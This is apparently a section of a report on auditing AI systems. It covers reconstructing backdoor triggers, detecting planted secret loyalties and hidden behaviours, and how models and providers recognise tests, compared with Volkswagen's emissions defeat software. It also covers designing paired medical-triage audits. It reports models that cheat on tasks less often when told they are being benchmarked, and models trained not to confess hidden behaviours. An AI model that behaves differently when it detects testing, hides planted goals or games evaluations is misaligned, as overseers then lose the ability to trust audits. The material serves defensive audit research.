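### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can sometimes reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts poisoned training examples a model has memorised, finds text that recurs in them and ranks the recurring pieces as possible triggers. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a planted tendency to write insecure code. It is designed mainly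 for fixed phrases and may miss a trigger that depends on context, such as a user's political views.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This method does not rely on memorised examples. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but its training prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

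One test of the method used a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest disagreement, although its prompts did not contain the full trigger. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only when users said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method detected this trigger too, though less clearly.

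The method has several weaknesses. For one DeepSeek model, no group related to Chinese censorship reached the top ten. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, no related topics can point to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output is a list of topics to investigate, so the auditor still has to work out what the trigger is.

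*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a hidden behaviour without searching for its trigger. Kane and colleagues train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model learns it. Models that already had the behaviour in some hidden context learned it more readily than similar models without it. The method distinguished the models in five pairs that ten kinds of prompt attack had failed to tell apart. But the auditor needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, and the method does not reveal when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

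Other methods work only once the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to activations could detect almost perfectly when certain experimental models were about to misbehave. A hospital could use such a classifier to monitor a deployed system, but in a test it would flag nothing until someone entered the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that the internal features that best indicate a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so an auditor who switches them off may leave the backdoor working.

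### When an AI agent does the auditing

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on the same models. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four versions, which differed in how the researchers planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

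With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, and raised success to 58.0% without access to the suspect model's internals. Tools that used the internals helped with the models easiest to audit, but reduced success by almost 4 percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. Steering a model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the model then confessed to faults it did not have.

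One behaviour depended on the user's employer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up by comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

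Auditors could use the same technique, having the model write the user's messages, to find attributes for a paired test that nobody had thought to list. It isn't reliable, though. When Lamerton and Roger tried it, they learned nothing until they supplied the politician's name. But they used only ten fixed prompts at each level and counted a response only if it matched the planted loyalty, so a more persistent auditor might have found a useful hint.

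### Guessing who might benefit

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that specific principals give defenders a "tractable defensive foothold". Few people have both the means and a reason to tamper with a model's training, so an auditor can list the most likely ones. The paper points to Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk would be an obvious name to test first. xAI called the model's behaviour unintended.

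Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a possible principal and a possible condition, with about 20 conversations for each. If the auditor knows the condition, 200 principals require 4,000 conversations. With 50 possible conditions, the total rises to 200,000. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a moderately long list. A small research group may be unable to afford it, but a large AI company probably could for a model with millions of users. As with any screening, the company would have to retest suspicious combinations on new conversations.

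The condition is harder to guess than the principal. An auditor who knows that a politician would benefit from a loyal model still doesn't know whether the loyalty activates for angry supporters, in one region or during the week before an election. Lamerton and Roger's condition also included signs that the conversation was real and not a test, similar to the check in Volkswagen's emissions software. A principal may also benefit when a model harms a rival, so the principal's name might never appear in the conversation.

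Suppose the auditor's list has an 80% chance of including the principal and, independently, a 50% chance of including the trigger condition. Even if the audit catches every loyalty whose principal and trigger are both listed, it has only a 40% chance of catching a secret loyalty. If the auditor initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model had one, a clean result should lower that only to about 3%.

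Guessing a similar politician may be enough to expose the behaviour if the attacker left near misses out of the training data. These are conversations in which the model refuses to help extreme supporters of various other politicians, and the model trained without them also encouraged supporters of similar politicians. An attacker can prevent this by adding near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did, but an auditor who can read the training data might notice thousands of these refusals and wonder why there are so many.

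## Volkswagen's emissions software: when a product recognises that it is being tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars checked for tests long before Lamerton and Roger's models did. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test.

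US regulators test a new car on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed pattern of speeds that, in the main US test, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The pattern is public so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that this also lets a manufacturer program the car to recognise the test. Volkswagen's software checked measurements such as time and distance travelled. If they did not match a test, the software cut back the emissions controls.

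Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limits and sell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Running in test mode seemed to wear out parts of the exhaust system, so in 2014 they changed the software to start each journey in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on a dynamometer is not steered.

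### How road measurements exposed the difference

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They had first checked the cars for faults and found none. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on a mountain route.

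The two cars with the worst emissions on the road had passed the test in California's own laboratory, with roughly a half and a third of the permitted emissions. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. Testing more cars in the laboratory would have produced more passes. The researchers found the problem because they compared the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

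Even on the road, a short test could have missed the excess emissions. One of the Volkswagens averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

The road measurements did not show why the emissions were so high. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data that pointed to innocent mechanical causes, while the regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for such software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion. It also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable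 equipment.

Contag and colleagues later searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. That method works on conventional programs, where the check is code that somebody wrote, but not on language models.

### What recognition does to a paired test

Suppose a triage system refers version *a* of a case urgently with probability *p<sub>a</sub>* in ordinary use and version *b* with probability *p<sub>b</sub>*. If it recognises a test, it refers either version with probability *t*. Let *q<sub>a</sub>* and *q<sub>b</sub>* be the probabilities that it recognises each version as a test. The audit then measures

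$$D=(1-q_a)\,p_a-(1-q_b)\,p_b+(q_a-q_b)\,t$$

If the system is equally likely to recognise both versions, this reduces to (1 − *q*)(*p<sub>a</sub>* − *p<sub>b</sub>*). If it recognises 90% of test cases, a true gap of 4 points would be measured as 0.4 points. With 10% discordant pairs, the auditor would need about 49,000 pairs to detect the smaller gap, instead of 490 for the true one. If the system recognises every test case, neither version ever shows the behaviour, and the auditor cannot detect the gap with any number of pairs.

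Recognition can also create a false gap. Suppose the system treats men and women alike, urgently referring 50% of patients in ordinary use and 60% when it recognises a test. The auditor takes real records of men and edits them to describe women. If the system recognises 30% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions as tests, the audit will show women getting urgent referrals 5 percentage points more often.

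If an audit starts with equal numbers of men's and women's records and swaps the gender in each, this error cancels out as long as the edits are equally noticeable in both directions. Rickman had Llama 3 copy each care record before the gender was swapped, which also helps because a model has then rewritten both versions.

### How well language models recognise tests

A language model can recognise many tests without being programmed to, because they differ visibly from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether complete conversations came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. It relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. The tidy patient descriptions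 in many medical audits probably make them recognisable too.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of both. The measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best. These scores may overstate what models notice unprompted, because asking whether a record is a test draws attention to the clues. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's normal traffic.

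Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 brought up being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who finds no remarks about testing in a model's outputs therefore learns little about whether it recognised the test. Telling models that they are talking to real users doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%.

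There is less evidence about how much recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour so far were modest. A later model seems to have reacted more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

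None of these studies measured how a model treats different patients, so it is unclear whether a model's ability to recognise tests hides demographic gaps. A developer could cause this unintentionally. Training a model on published bias tests might teach it to treat men and women alike in cases written in that style, but have much less effect on how it treats them in untidy clinical notes.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

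The company that runs a system can recognise an audit even if the model can't. The queries may come from a known account, or hundreds may arrive overnight. Pairing is also a clue, because few real customers submit the same patient's case twice with only the sex changed. The company could send these queries to a more careful model and give everyone else the usual one. An AI agent can also pick up clues from its surroundings. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

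The trigger here is being an ordinary customer, so Srivastava's argument about triggers that never appear in a test applies. Suppose the true gap for customers is either zero or 8 points, and the provider gives the auditor the same answers in both cases. The auditor's estimate must then be off by at least 4 points in one of them, however many queries the auditor sends.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied a more constrained provider, which may change its model after the audit but must keep the same answers to the auditor's queries. They proved that if the provider's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries estimates a gap between groups better than random sampling. Such a flexible model can match all the recorded answers and still treat everyone else differently. Well-chosen queries help with a simple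 model, because each answer limits how the model can treat other cases.

The auditor therefore needs queries that neither the model nor the provider can distinguish from a customer's. Sending the two halves of a pair from different accounts on different days makes the pairing harder to spot. The product may change between the two dates, so the auditor should randomise which half goes first.

### Unannounced testers

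A hospital can repeat the Volkswagen comparison by submitting the same cases through an announced test account and through the channel that patients or staff normally use. This is a paired test in which the attribute is whether the test is announced. If the two channels give different results for 10% of cases, the hospital would need about 1,960 cases to detect a 2-point difference between them. It would need about 3,900 cases to detect a 2-point change in the gap between men and women, because the gap measured in each channel has its own random error. Each of those cases would be submitted four times, as a man and as a woman through each channel.

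Unannounced testers can supply the second channel. If the hospital's contract permits tests with fictitious patients, it should allow them at any time without further notice. But testers are expensive, and each can present only a limited number of illnesses before the service detects the testing. Someone at the hospital should keep a list of the fictitious patients and be able to stop a test immediately if it delays a real patient's care.

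Running the cases on a separate copy of the system avoids that danger, but a copy the vendor has set up for the auditor is much like the emissions laboratory. If the hospital relies on one, it should check a sample of the results against the live system.

### Real records

Real records contain abbreviations, repetitions and gaps that invented cases usually lack. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had a model write the next reply. On three measures of how often GPT-5.2 noticed or reasoned about being tested, the rates in these replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The rates in standard tests were much further from those in real use.

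Realistic inputs are not enough if the test's software differs from the live product's. Using replays, researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live product.

Privacy rules also affect which records an auditor can use. Williams and colleagues included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, so their estimates describe only the remaining traffic. A hospital that uses only the records of consenting patients has the same limitation, and patients who distrust the hospital may be less likely to consent and more likely to receive worse treatment.

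Removing identifying details can spoil a paired test, because names and places are often the cues the auditor wants to vary. A note containing "[NAME]" also looks artificial. The auditor can instead insert realistic invented names and use each one consistently throughout the record. This doesn't make the record anonymous, because a rare disease and a date of admission may be enough to identify someone.

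In the United States, a hospital can generally use its own records to check the quality of care without asking each patient. Research intended for publication usually needs either the patients' permission or a waiver from a review board, so the hospital should decide before it starts whether it is doing a quality check or research.

### Swapped copies of live cases

A hospital can get even closer to ordinary use by copying cases as they arrive. The live system handles the original as usual. Software then changes the patient's sex, name and pronouns in a copy and sends it through the same production system. The second result goes only to the auditor, not to the clinician. A service with 500 cases a day that copied one in ten would collect 1,960 pairs in about 40 days.

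One case in each pair now comes from real use, but the other is still an edited text. The hospital should therefore send two more copies of some cases. One is unchanged and measures the noise floor. The other replaces the patient's name with another name of the same sex, as a negative control for the editing. If this control changes the result as often as the swapped copy does, and in the same direction, the editing may explain the gap.

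The copy also has to be consistent with everything else the system reads. If the system uses the patient's number to look up earlier notes, it will find a man's history attached to a woman's case. The hospital has to capture and edit those notes too, so the method only works for cases that its software can edit reliably. The method is also hard to apply to an AI scribe, because changing a live voice may leave audible traces.

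A system that can order tests or book beds must not do so for the copy. Williams and colleagues dealt with this problem in programming work by having another model imitate the replies of outside tools. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same task. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6% of cases at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had extra help, such as the original conversation and a copy of the code. Hospital software may be harder to imitate.

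The auditor also has obligations to the patients. If the system tells a woman to wait but sends the copy that describes her as a man to hospital, the auditor has evidence that she may be in danger, so a clinician has to review such cases the same day. If 10% of 50 daily pairs are discordant, the clinician will have about five cases to review each day, some of which will be noise. The audit results should be stored before the review so that the clinician's decision can't affect them.

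Patients may reasonably object to a hospital sending a false description of them to a company, even if the company already processes their real record. The hospital should tell patients that it runs such checks and let them opt out. Its contract should also forbid the vendor to train on the copies and require the vendor to delete them, since they combine real illnesses with false personal details.

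The greatest practical danger is that a copy ends up in the patient's record. A wrong sex in the record can change which results a laboratory flags as abnormal and which cancer screening the patient is offered, and other hospitals may import the mistake before anyone notices. The software that sends the copies should have no permission to write to patient records, place orders or send bills. The hospital should confirm this with invented patients before copying any real cases, then search the records for the copies' code numbers every day of the audit.
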